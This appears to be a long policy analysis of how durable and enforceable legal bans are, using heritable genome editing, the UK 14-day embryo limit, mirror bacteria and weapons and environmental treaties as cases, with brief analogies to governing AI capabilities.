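An earlier draft of the Chinese law covered only implantation "in violation of relevant State regulations", as Morrison Foerster's *China to Criminalize Human Genetic Resources Violations* reported. That wording would have let a ministry narrow the crime by changing its own rules. The legislature deleted the phrase, so the final text bans the act itself, whether or not the person has a medical licence.

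The law still leaves much to the courts. Xue and Shang note that it does not define "serious", and the legislature explained the new crime only briefly. The law therefore describes the forbidden act precisely but leaves open when it deserves punishment. The crime also does not cover laboratory research, because it begins with implantation. A scientist who edits an embryo and destroys it within 14 days does not commit it. Few AI capabilities offer such a convenient place to draw the line, since researchers and attackers can use the same model.

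Softer rules have begun to leave more room for future change. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research moved heritable editing from "prohibited" to "currently not permitted". Guidelines from a Chinese national ethics committee in July 2024 call clinical research on it irresponsible for now, but describe conditions under which the authorities might consider it. Zou and colleagues think the tone has become more supportive of innovation. If the committee changed its mind, doctors would still be subject to the criminal article until the legislature amended it or the courts read "serious" narrowly. The statute may therefore keep a limit in place after expert opinion has changed, which is an advantage only if the experts are wrong.

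### Would a statute have stopped him?

The guidelines may have failed in this case because they had no legal force. Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for the editing technique, has argued that moratoria are no longer strong enough to prevent unethical work. If the sanction is close to zero, the expected penalty is also close to zero, however good the inspectors are.

The other reading is that He Jiankui's secret project would have evaded a statute as well. He forged documents and arranged false blood tests, and neither the wording nor the legal status of the guidelines made that easier. He already risked prison under the law against unlicensed medical practice, and that did not stop him. Enforcing a tougher law on embryos would have required someone to notice what he was doing, and he had bypassed the ethics committee that was supposed to notice.

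He Jiankui had told several scientists in other countries about his plans, and none of them informed the public. Chen and colleagues think that earlier disclosure could have prevented at least some of the births, and they note that the project closed as soon as the news came out. The scientists risked being seen as troublemakers, had received the information in confidence, and had no obvious body to report it to. Making the procedure a crime might have persuaded some of them to speak, but it would not have created a body to receive their reports.

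The argument from secrecy has a weakness, however, because He Jiankui did not intend to keep the secret. He announced the births himself and presented the work at an international summit in Hong Kong. Chen and colleagues suggest that he may have expected congratulations, and the website of the *People's Daily* did at first celebrate a historic breakthrough before deleting the story. Going public made his detection almost certain, so the penalty he expected mattered more than the chance of being caught. A named crime with a prison term would have made that penalty much clearer than a law on medical licences. It might also have deterred the practitioners who edited and implanted the embryos for him. He could have responded to such a law by moving abroad or hiding the births permanently, but hiding them would have denied him the fame he seems to have wanted.

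On the available evidence, the lack of a specific crime probably mattered. But the case also shows that a criminal law would have protected the first embryos only if it had dissuaded someone beforehand.

It is harder to say whether exposure and prosecution deterred others. Denis Rebrikov, a Russian scientist, proposed editing embryos to prevent inherited deafness, but Zou and colleagues report that he has not gone ahead because the Russian authorities have not approved it. His case is better evidence that requiring advance approval works than that a prison sentence in China deterred him. Other known cases may also be rare because the technique remains unsafe and because most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can have their embryos tested and choose a healthy one.

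Comparing countries does not help much either. In the survey of 39 countries that Liu cites, 25 banned the procedure by law and only four, including China, by guidelines. The one known case occurred in China, under guidelines, but a single case cannot establish a pattern, and China was also one of the few countries with both the expertise and the ambition to do this first.

Records of what He Jiankui and his team believed about the law would be better evidence. If they went ahead because they thought they could not go to prison, that would strongly support the first reading. If they never considered the question, or knew about the licensing offence and accepted the risk, the second reading would look stronger. Researchers could also ask scientists and clinics that dropped plans for similar work whether they had feared prosecution, exposure or harm to the child.

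A prosecution under the 2021 article would show that the authorities can detect a breach and that a court can decide what "serious" means. Zou and colleagues' 2025 review describes the new crime without mentioning a case under it, but the review covers legislation and policy, not court records. A prosecution would also mean that the threat of prison had failed to deter at least one person, so the number of cases alone cannot measure the law's success. Scientists who heard of a planned pregnancy could report it through the international channel that Chen and colleagues discuss before any embryo was implanted, and their reports would provide a count of attempts that includes those never prosecuted.

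## How well have legal bans in biology lasted?

Since 1990 British law has forbidden scientists to keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days. The International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR), a professional body, had the same limit in its guidelines but relaxed it in 2021, while Parliament has kept the legal limit. Because the law and the voluntary rule were nearly identical, comparing them is a better test of what legal force adds than comparing the 1974 pause with China's guidelines.

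### A limit that anyone can count

The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body, was born in England in 1978. The government later set up a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock, which proposed the 14-day limit on cultivating human embryos in its 1984 report (BioNews, *Should we extend the 14 day period for cultivating human embryos*).

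Warnock's committee accepted that an embryo develops continuously and that no single stage matters more than the others. It still wanted a precise limit, because the public was anxious about what laboratories might do. The committee chose a point just before the primitive streak usually appears. The streak is a faint line of cells that marks the future axis of the body, and until it forms, an embryo can still split into twins. The possibility of twinning gave people who disagreed about the moral status of embryos a reason to accept the same limit.

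A limit in days is also easy to check. People cared about the embryo's stage of development, and the number of days is a proxy for it. An inspector can compare the date of fertilisation in the laboratory's records with the date when scientists destroyed the embryo, and does not have to judge how far the embryo had developed.

Under the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990*, nobody may create, keep or use an embryo outside the body without a licence. No licence may cover an embryo after the primitive streak appears or after 14 days, whichever comes first. The Act therefore uses both a stage of development and a number of days that serves as a proxy for it. The regulator judges each application within these limits, but it has no power to approve a longer experiment, even if ministers or scientists pressed it to do so.

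That regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), started work in 1991 and was the first of its kind in the world. It can suspend or remove a licence but cannot impose a fine, according to HFEA's *House of Lords debate* (2026), a briefing for members of the upper house. Because closing a clinic also hurts its patients, the HFEA wants a lighter penalty that it could use more often. In the debate itself (Hansard, 2026), the fertility specialist Lord Winston complained that inspectors had called his laboratory the best they had visited, and that a different team gave it a terrible review a year later although nothing had changed. This is one scientist's grievance, but it suggests that not every inspectorate is as consistent as the one in Australia's nursing homes, and that inspectors have more room to disagree about a laboratory's quality than about a date.

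### When the limit began to matter

The 14-day limit did not restrict researchers for its first 25 years, because human embryos survived in the laboratory for five or six days at most. In 2016, two scientific papers showed that embryos could live much longer, as the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British research body, explained after a workshop on the subject. Laboratories now destroy embryos at day 14 because the law requires it. The limit is 36 years old, but only the last ten years are good evidence of its durability.

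The ISSCR's 2016 guidelines allowed research on embryos only until the primitive streak appeared or 14 days had passed. The society relaxed this limit about five years later. Its 2021 revision asked national academies, funders and regulators to lead a public discussion about allowing longer experiments, as Zou and colleagues describe. If the public broadly supports such experiments and local law permits them, a specialised scientific and ethical review can now consider individual proposals. The same revision softened the society's wording on heritable genome editing to "currently not permitted", which implies that the ban is temporary.

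The ISSCR relaxed its voluntary limit soon after it began to restrict scientists' work, while the British statute stayed in place. This is partly because the ISSCR represents the people who want to do the experiments and can publish new guidelines whenever it chooses. To change the statute, a British government has to find parliamentary time and a majority for a subject that divides voters and brings it little benefit. However, the ISSCR's change was smaller than it may seem, because its guidelines still defer to national law and so gave British members no new freedom. The statute may also have survived through inertia rather than conviction.

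A Dutch vote is better evidence of conviction, because legislators reopened the subject and kept the 14-day limit. On 10 November 2026 the Dutch Senate voted by 38 to 35 to let scientists create embryos purely for research, according to Infobae's *Países Bajos aprobó una ley que permite crear embriones humanos* (2026). Until then they could use only embryos left over from IVF, which were already too old to show what happens in the first hours after fertilisation. The new law still bars scientists from keeping the embryos for more than 14 days or implanting them. Opponents warned that it would open the way to designer babies.

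### The proposal for 28 days

In November 2024 the HFEA recommended letting researchers apply, case by case, to grow human embryos past day 14, up to day 28 (BioNews, *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*). The HFEA argued that older embryos could provide valuable information for purposes the law already accepts. Supporters hope to learn more about miscarriage and congenital disorders. Some opponents reject all embryo research. The HFEA acknowledged that others want scientists to learn more from the first 14 days before anyone extends the limit.

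The HFEA found evidence of public support for a longer limit, provided that regulation is robust. Right To Life UK, which campaigns against the change, says respondents to the HFEA's consultation overwhelmingly opposed it. Both could be right, since anyone can answer a consultation and people with strong views are most likely to do so.

The limit is harder to amend because the law defines it in two ways, which also made it hard to evade. If Parliament replaced 14 days with 28 but left the reference to the primitive streak, scientists would still have to stop at about the same time as they do now.

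The limit in British law is still 14 days. In June 2026 the government told the House of Lords that it was considering its options but had no time to reform the Act in that session. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics has held a citizens' summit with more than 100 participants as part of a review of the limit. On 3 December 2026 its *Public dialogue* still presented three possible futures for the rule.

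Baroness Deech, a former head of the HFEA, suggested in the Lords debate that ministers might extend the limit by statutory instrument, a form of secondary legislation that Parliament approves or rejects but usually cannot amend. The limit would then be easier to update as science advances, but also easier to weaken, because the government would not need to pass a new Act.

### Embryo models and the legal definition

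Scientists can now study early human development without using an embryo, by growing stem cells into structures that imitate one, called stem cell-based embryo models. The Act defines an embryo as "a live human embryo", which does not settle whether a close enough imitation counts. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics considers the models outside the existing British framework, so there is no statutory limit on how long a laboratory may grow them. Since 2024 a voluntary code from Cambridge Reproduction and the Progress Educational Trust, a charity, has offered some guidance.

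In June 2026 a Chinese team reported an embryo model that had passed through the period of development that the 14-day limit closes to researchers. Between about day 14 and day 21, a natural embryo's flat disc of cells turns into three layers, which later give rise to all the organs. The model also formed these layers, then a neural tube, a primitive gut and a simple heart chamber that contracted by itself, according to Nova's *Китайски учени създадоха изкуствен човешки ембрион, способен да развива органи* (2026).

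An embryo model is not an embryo. Cadena 3's *Modelos de embriones humanos cultivados en laboratorio presentan sorpresas en su desarrollo* reported that researchers in Sydney compared four leading ways of making models of an earlier stage, and none fully reproduced a natural embryo. The bioethicist Insoo Hyun said in Harvard Gazette's *You’re getting a divorce. What happens to the frozen embryo?* (2026) that a model could not yet develop into a human being. The law is right to exclude the models if its aim is to protect potential people, but if the aim is to prevent experiments on anything that might feel pain, a model with a developed nervous system would raise the same concern as an embryo.

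Australia instead treated the models as embryos under its law, which the Nuffield Council reports effectively halted the research there. Both countries were trying to apply an old definition to something new, and British law may cover too little while Australian law covers too much. The Council proposes that Parliament declare models and embryos legally distinct, ban anyone from implanting a model in a person or animal for reproduction, and let regulators test more flexible oversight for the rest.

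The definition has worked better in another borderline case. Scientists in England who studied a donated embryo 16 to 19 days old did not break the law, because the embryo was not "live" in the ordinary sense of the word. Bristows' *Could research on 16 19 day human embryo provide insight* explains that a separate statute on human tissue applied instead.

The British limit on embryo research is still in force, but scientists can now use embryo models, which the statute does not mention, to observe much of what the limit prevented them from studying. A ban on AI systems trained in a certain way could fail similarly if developers found another way to build a system with the same dangerous ability.

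### How countries ban heritable editing

The main treaty against heritable genome editing is the Oviedo Convention, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in 1997. It allows changes to the human genome only for medical purposes, and only if the aim is not to alter the genome of any descendants. It binds only the states that ratify it, and they must set their own penalties. Germany, France and Italy have criminal penalties for modifying embryos, according to *Navigating the human gene editing scene and proposing a new governance framework* (Borham, Elgarhy and colleagues, 2026).

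The fullest count of national policies comes from a 2020 survey by the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues. *Recent Developments in the Regulation of Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Soni, 2024) reports that they found relevant documents in 96 of the 106 countries they examined. No country allowed anyone to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and 70 had clear policies against it. Policy on laboratory research was much less settled. Eleven countries allowed scientists to edit embryos that they would never implant, 19 prohibited it, and 56 had no clear policy.

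The figure of 70 shows how widely governments disapprove of the practice, but it is weak evidence of enforcement. The survey counted guidelines and codes as well as statutes, so a count limited to laws with penalties would be lower. The 70 included China, for example, which had not yet made the practice a crime.

Old laws can also be hard to apply to editing. A South African statute, drafted with cloning in mind, forbids manipulating genetic material "in order to achieve the reproduction of a human being". Soni explains that it covers heritable editing if "reproduction" means having children, but not if it means making a copy of someone. The country's soft law on editing was easy to loosen and then tighten again. In 2024 its research ethics council issued guidelines that set out a regulated path for research on heritable editing and contemplated the eventual birth of children with edited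 genomes. Critics objected, and the council revoked the guidelines in July 2025. Borham and colleagues blame the narrow consultation, which had involved only research ethics committees.

The United States relies on a clause in its annual budget law to prevent pregnancies with edited embryos. Anyone who wants to test an edited embryo in a pregnancy needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and the clause forbids the agency to spend money reviewing applications for such tests, so permission is impossible to get. The clause does not declare editing wrong or set a prison term, and it does not stop private laboratories from editing embryos that they never implant.

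Congress has to renew the clause every year. If one budget omitted it, the FDA could consider applications, although it could still refuse them as unsafe. Britain's 14-day limit, by contrast, stays in force unless Parliament changes it. The American clause has nevertheless lasted about a decade, which suggests that a temporary ban can survive as long as few influential people want to remove it.

### The companies that want to edit embryos

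That condition may no longer hold. Several American start-ups now want to edit embryos, including Preventive in San Francisco and Bootstrap Bio. A third, Manhattan Genomics, closed in March 2026 after a conflict between its founders, according to Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance*. One founder, Cathy Tie, then started Origin Genomics in New York. A biologist who had worked in the field for six years told Undark that he had seen no sign of a push towards clinical use until several companies appeared in 2025.

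Tie says she wants to change the law rather than evade it. In NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*, she describes testing editing tools on stem cells taken from donated embryos that carry disease-causing mutations. She hopes the results will eventually persuade Congress to drop the budget clause and regulators in other countries to reconsider their rules. One couple who donated embryos have also invested in the company, because the wife carries a mutation that causes bowel cancer and they want children without it. Families like theirs could persuade Congress more easily than the companies' investors could.

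A ban that applies at implantation is easy to avoid if the embryo can be sent abroad first. Undark reports concern that companies could offer genome editing in countries with laxer laws, and the lawyer and bioethicist Alta Charo told NPR that she fears "genome-editing tourism". In an earlier case involving a different technique, reported in 2016, a team led by John Zhang created an embryo in New York with a donor's mitochondria, the parts of a cell that produce its energy, and sent it to a clinic in Mexico for transfer to the patient. Johnson and Bowman (2022), in *Inherited regulation for advanced ARTs*, note that an ethics board had approved the method in Mexico but none had done so in the United States.

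So far the companies have announced no pregnancy, and their laboratory work does not need the permission that the clause blocks. But they have changed the political pressure on the clause. Before 2025 hardly anyone stood to make money from repealing the American ban, so its survival until then is weak evidence that it will last.

### An exception that Parliament wrote

Mitochondria carry a small amount of their own DNA, which children inherit from their mothers, and faults in it can cause severe disease. In mitochondrial donation, doctors combine the parents' nuclear DNA with an egg that contains a donor's healthy mitochondria. A girl born this way can pass the donor's mitochondrial DNA on to her children, so the technique makes a heritable change even though it edits no genes.

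Britain decided to allow the technique openly. Parliament amended the 1990 Act in 2008 so that later regulations could permit it, and approved those regulations in 2015 after several years of ethical review and public consultation. Johnson and Bowman report that clinics may use it only to prevent mitochondrial disease, that they need a special licence, and that the HFEA must approve each treatment. When they wrote, only one clinic, in Newcastle, had a licence.

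Editing an embryo's nuclear DNA to start a pregnancy is still illegal in Britain more than a decade after this exception was made, although supporters of bans sometimes fear that a single exception will destroy a prohibition. The exception names a group of diseases and a set of procedures, so nobody can easily stretch it to cover other kinds of editing. It also shows how a ban can change without anyone breaking it. The 2008 amendment let Parliament decide later through regulations, as Baroness Deech now suggests for the 14-day limit, but only for one defined purpose. A general power to move the time limit would give ministers more freedom.

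### Mirror bacteria

In December 2024 a large group of scientists called in the journal *Science* for a ban on creating mirror bacteria, which nobody has yet made, unless compelling evidence showed that they would be safe. Many of the molecules in living things come in one of two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Natural proteins use left-handed building blocks and natural DNA is right-handed, but in a mirror bacterium both would be reversed. The scientists feared that predators and immune systems might not recognise such an organism, and that it could therefore multiply unchecked and devastate ecosystems.

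This ban is easy to accept because scientists cannot yet build even an ordinary bacterium from synthetic parts. The treaty against biological weapons already covers hostile uses, so the difficult cases involve peaceful research. Mirror proteins could be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down less easily. One laboratory has already made mirror enzymes that copy mirror DNA, along with parts of a mirror ribosome, the machine that would build proteins inside a mirror cell.

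In *Building Decision Points Into Research's Slipperiest Slopes*, Devaraj, Isaacs and colleagues support the ban but think it is incomplete, because the *Science* article hardly says which earlier steps should remain legal. People could read the article as permitting everything up to the last easy step, or as forbidding any work that might one day help, which in principle includes all of biochemistry. Devaraj, Isaacs and colleagues suggest five points where research could stop while scientists and the public reconsider.

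| Forbidden step | Research that could continue | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Building an ordinary ribosome from scratch | Work on mirror molecules and natural ribosomes | Loses useful research unrelated to mirror life |
| Building a mirror ribosome | Mirror versions of other cell parts | Loses an efficient way to make mirror drugs |
| Enclosing mirror machinery in a cell wall or membrane | Mirror ribosomes and other separate parts | Leaves little distance to a living cell |
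| Making a mirror cell that can reproduce | Mirror cells that cannot reproduce | Scientists would have little reason to work up to this line |
| Making a mirror cell that can survive outside the laboratory | Mirror cells that live only in controlled conditions | Safety depends on the controls never failing |

Devaraj and colleagues suggest that the mirror ribosome could be the forbidden step for now, though they do not insist on any of the five options. A viable mirror cell needs a mirror ribosome, and a scientist could hardly build one by accident. By contrast, they criticise a proposal to allow gene editing only for "serious" diseases, because people will disagree about whether deafness or extreme shortness counts as serious. They also think a line needs some moral meaning, or nobody will see a reason to stop there.

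Devaraj and colleagues' model of a strong line separates editing a patient's body cells from making changes that descendants inherit. They say it has held for 50 years, which overstates its record. He Jiankui crossed it in 2018, Britain had already permitted one kind of heritable change, and for most of the 50 years nobody had a practical way to edit an embryo. The line did make people stop and argue before they went further, which is what Devaraj and colleagues want from it.

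A scientist who built a mirror ribosome would know it, but others might not. Where there is no law, Devaraj and colleagues expect professional disgrace to restrain most researchers, and it probably would. A company that saw a profit in mirror drugs might be harder to restrain. It would have no use for a mirror bacterium that could escape, but it might well want the ribosome. Banning mirror ribosomes would therefore be safer than banning only mirror bacteria, but harder for governments to defend.

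## What do weapons and environmental treaties show about enforcement?

Inspectors, police and courts can enforce a national ban on embryo research. No police force can make a government obey a treaty, so treaty members have to rely on exposure, sanctions and self-interest instead. Five treaties on weapons and pollution make a useful comparison because all of them are legally binding, but they differ in how precisely they define what they forbid, whether anyone checks compliance, and how much their members wanted what they gave up. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* traces the idea of AI red lines partly to three of them, the bans on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which prohibit some risks outright because they are considered too grave to manage.

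### Biological weapons: a ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans its members from developing, making or keeping biological agents in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification, and from building weapons to deliver them. A laboratory may keep a little anthrax to test a vaccine, but it may not grow tonnes of it for missiles. Because the ban depends on purpose rather than on a list of forbidden germs, it has covered genetic engineering and other new techniques without amendment.

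An inspector who found anthrax would still have to work out why it was there. No inspector has faced that problem so far, because the Biological Weapons Convention has no independent body to inspect its 189 members, as Prior (2026) points out in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*. A state that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation.

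The Soviet Union, a permanent member of the UN Security Council, signed the Biological Weapons Convention just as it began a massive expansion of its own weapons programme. The programme continued under Russia into at least the 1990s, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, which was nominally a civilian maker of medicines and vaccines and had about forty sites. The Federation gives one estimate of 25,000 to 32,000 people in the wider network, plus about 10,000 in Defence Ministry laboratories. Roughly half of Biopreparat's staff worked on cures and antidotes, which provided good cover for the half who worked on weapons.

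In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Some Western governments suspected otherwise, but the Biological Weapons Convention gave them no right to inspect the site. They learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. A more precise definition would not have helped, because the treaty already clearly banned what the Soviet Union did.

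Without inspectors, an innocent state also has no good way to clear itself. Testimony in the US House of Representatives' *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014) describes a Soviet campaign that began in 1949 and for decades falsely accused the United States of using biological weapons. In 2022 Russia formally complained to the Security Council about American-supported laboratories in Ukraine. Only Russia and China voted for an investigation, and ten of the fifteen members abstained.

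Negotiators worked from 1995 to 2001 on a protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention that would have added declarations, visits to laboratories and investigations of suspected breaches. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch determined cheats and would expose the secrets of drug companies and American defensive research. The argument had some merit, because the same fermenter can grow a vaccine or a weapon, and staff can sterilise it before a visitor arrives. Inspectors might miss a hidden flask, but they would have had a much better chance of noticing a programme that employed tens of thousands of people.

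The members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) are negotiating again, in a working group that must report to a review conference in 2027. By August 2026 they had formally agreed on 90.6 percent of the text, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports from the talks. That figure overstates how close they are to agreement, because the chair had set aside several of the most divisive subjects and no delegation has to stand by the agreed passages if the report fails. The group works by consensus, Russia and Iran have raised objections in recent sessions, and the United States questioned the words "legally-binding" in the passages on verification. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) counted five negotiating days left, beginning on 7 December 2026. CBW Events reports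 that some delegates have privately wondered whether to take the subject to a different forum if the talks fail.

CBW Events still gives the treaty much of the credit for biological weapons never becoming widespread, but armies had other reasons to avoid them. Germs take days to work and can infect the side that releases them. The United States had also renounced its own biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty existed.

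### Chemical weapons: a broad ban with lists for inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, defines chemical weapons by purpose. Any toxic chemical is a weapon unless its owner has it for a permitted use, such as industry or medicine, in an amount that fits that use. The treaty also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, which determine what governments have to declare and which sites inspectors visit.

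Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention contains nerve agents such as sarin, which have almost no peaceful use, and no country may hold more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total. Schedule 3 contains chemicals such as phosgene, a weapon in the First World War that manufacturers now use to make plastics. Governments must declare any plant that makes more than 30 tonnes of it a year. Chlorine is on none of the lists because industry uses so much of it, but using it as a weapon still breaks the treaty.

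Because the ban is broad, nobody can escape it by inventing a chemical that the lists omit. Inspections follow the narrow lists, so inspectors do not have to judge the intentions behind every chemical plant in the world.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the inspectorate for the Chemical Weapons Convention, verified the destruction of about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons declared by eight countries. The United States destroyed the last of them in July 2023. This is the best record of any disarmament inspectorate, but it covers only weapons that countries had admitted to having. Members can also demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, but none did in the treaty's first 25 years, partly because an inspection that found nothing would embarrass the accuser.

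The Chemical Weapons Convention's lists of controlled chemicals had a serious gap. In March 2018 attackers in the English city of Salisbury poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, with a Novichok, a type of nerve agent that Soviet chemists had developed decades earlier. The treaty already banned making Novichoks as weapons, but they were not on its Schedule 1 list, so the rules on declaring and inspecting listed chemicals did not apply to them. In November 2019 the treaty's members agreed to add them, following one proposal from the United States, Canada and the Netherlands and another from Russia, which denied any part in the attack. The change took effect in June 2020 without ratification by national parliaments, because the treaty has a simplified procedure for updating its lists.

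This was the first time the members had changed the schedules. A Russian chemist had revealed the Novichok programme in the early 1990s, so the schedules omitted a known danger for more than 25 years, although the general ban had covered it since 1997. Updated schedules can also do little about a government that is willing to lie. In July 2026 Britain imposed sanctions on seven Russian scientists and two laboratories over the Salisbury attack and the death of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2024, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026).

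Syria tested the inspectors most severely. It joined in 2013 under the threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. But Syrian forces later attacked towns with chlorine, and in April 2017 they used sarin, which Syria claimed to have given up. A joint team from the UN and the OPCW blamed the government, and Russia vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate that November. The OPCW's members then voted to let the organisation identify attackers itself. Its investigators did so, and in 2021 the members suspended Syria's right to vote.

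Syria lost its voting rights at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague, a trivial penalty for gassing civilians. Inspectors eventually detected and proved the breaches, but any serious punishment depended on the UN Security Council, where Russia protected Syria. Inspectors gained wider access to suspected sites only after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024.

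### The Montreal Protocol: lists that members can tighten

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 controls chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. It lists each chemical and sets a timetable for ending its production. It has no general ban on harming ozone, so the list could easily have gone out of date.

The Montreal Protocol was designed to be easy to revise. If scientists find that a listed chemical is more harmful than expected, the members can bring forward its phase-out timetable at one of their regular meetings. They try to agree by consensus but may decide by a two-thirds majority that includes most of the developing countries voting and most of the others. The decision binds every member about six months later, and a government that objects can avoid it only by leaving the treaty. Adding a new chemical is slower because each country has to ratify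 a formal amendment.

The Montreal Protocol bars its members from trading listed ozone-depleting chemicals with countries outside the treaty, so a country that refused to join would have lost its suppliers and customers. Wealthier members also pay into a fund that helps developing countries convert their factories, and chemical companies could make money from the substitutes. Every member of the UN has joined, and production of the main ozone-depleting chemicals has fallen by about 99 percent.

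The most serious known breach of the Montreal Protocol involved CFC-11, a gas once used to make insulating foam. Production should have ended worldwide in 2010. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported that the gas was disappearing from the atmosphere more slowly than expected. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or roughly a quarter, since 2012, and concluded that somebody was probably making the gas again.

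The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, sent investigators to Chinese foam manufacturers, several of whom admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. In 2019 another team of scientists used readings from stations in South Korea and Japan, combined with models of the wind, to trace about 7,000 tonnes of the annual increase to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces. China had meanwhile begun a crackdown, and by 2019 global emissions were back to about their level before the rise.

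Scientists could discover the CFC-11 breach without inspecting factories. The gas has no natural source and spreads through the whole atmosphere, so a handful of monitoring stations can show that someone is releasing it. Even so, it took about six years to raise the alarm, and there were too few stations to trace all of the increase. AI training can't be detected this way, so *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes tracking the specialised chips it requires.

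The lists also led many manufacturers to replace CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. The members had to adopt an amendment in 2016 to phase those down as well.

### Blinding lasers: a weapon that armies could do without

In the mid-1990s, a Chinese company was marketing a laser that could damage people's eyes from a great distance, and the US Army was developing one that soldiers could mount on a rifle. In October 1995, before either weapon had spread, states meeting in Vienna adopted a protocol that forbids the use or transfer of laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently.

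Governments gave up very little under the protocol banning blinding laser weapons. They can still use lasers to measure distances, guide missiles, disable an enemy's sensors and dazzle people temporarily, and they do not break the protocol if one of these lasers blinds somebody by accident. Armies already had many other ways to put a soldier out of action, and they had reason to fear a cheap weapon that could end the careers of their own pilots. The Red Cross emphasized the horror of sudden, incurable blindness in its campaign for the ban.

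The protocol on blinding lasers has no inspectors, and there is no well-documented case of a member using one in battle. That record is good, but it is weak evidence that the ban works, since armies might have neglected the weapon anyway. The definition would also be hard to apply in a dispute, because it depends on what the designers intended. For example, a laser meant to dazzle a driver half a kilometre away may blind someone standing close to it. Many military uses of AI look harder to give up than blinding lasers, and governments have so far mostly made only voluntary declarations about them.

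### Landmines: a ban under threat of war

The Mine Ban Treaty, also called the Ottawa Convention, took effect in March 1999. It forbids members to use, make, store or transfer anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on them or comes close. It does not cover anti-vehicle mines. Members report on their own compliance, and campaigners and researchers publish an independent yearly survey, the Landmine Monitor.

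The treaty's definition still covers kinds of mines that nobody foresaw in 1997. Ukraine, which is a member, has been using mines that it makes with 3D printers and drops from drones, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). The treaty plainly covers these mines because a victim still sets them off. But five countries have left the treaty. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026, according to the United Nations' *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer*. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty.

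All five countries withdrew because of Russia, which never joined the treaty. The defence ministers of Poland and the Baltic states recommended withdrawal together in March 2025 (Liang, *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty*, 2025). The Polish government argued in its official notice that enemies could exploit "the military asymmetry created by our legal and moral restraint" (United Nations, *Poland*, 2025). Finland wrote that it wanted to be ready for long and large-scale warfare (United Nations, *Finland*, 2025). Its president accepted that the country faced no immediate military threat (Stubb, *Statement by President of the Republic of Finland Alexander Stubb*).

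The treaty's withdrawal rules help explain Finland's timing. A withdrawal takes effect six months after notice, but if the country is then in an armed conflict, it remains bound until the conflict ends. A government that thinks it may need mines therefore has to give notice at least six months before a war starts. Delval and Rogers (2026) argue in *Legality and Reality* that Russia's neighbours saw that this rule kept Ukraine bound and left while they lawfully could. The drafters wanted to bind members when they would be most tempted to break their promise, but the rule also gave members who feared war a reason to leave early.

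In July 2025 Ukraine told the UN that it was suspending the Mine Ban Treaty rather than withdrawing from it, arguing that nobody could have foreseen its circumstances when it joined. International law allows a state to suspend a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances, but Delval and Rogers find the argument hard to sustain for a treaty meant to restrain armies at war. The other members ruled in December 2025 that the treaty does not permit suspension, and called on Ukraine to "further engage". Mine Action Review's *Ukraine* calls Ukraine's conduct the most serious violation in the treaty's history, while noting that Russia has laid far more mines. As of August 2026 Ukraine had not formally given notice of withdrawal.

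Mines can be useful to a defender. Delval and Rogers say that a Russian line of trenches and dense minefields, more than 800 kilometres long, played a significant part in stopping Ukraine's 2023 offensive. But their evidence covers all kinds of mines, so it does not show how much anti-personnel mines contributed. Several delegations at the December meeting said that no military benefit could outweigh the harm to civilians.

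The countries that left the Ottawa Convention are already rearming. The National reports that Poland intends to buy almost 15 million anti-personnel mines and Finland plans to start producing a million in 2028. *Poland can mine border within 48 hours after Ottawa Convention exit* (Erling, Florkiewicz and Charlish, 2026) reports that Poland also wants to be able to mine its eastern border within 48 hours. In its notice of withdrawal, Poland promised to minimize harm to civilians and to use its weapons with "proportionality". It has thus replaced a precise ban with a general principle that it will interpret itself.

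Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) links new use and production of landmines to at least 6,929 deaths and injuries in 2025, the highest total since 2020. Withdrawals from the Mine Ban Treaty cannot explain that total, because no country had left until the last days of the year and the two worst-affected countries, Myanmar and Syria, never belonged to it.

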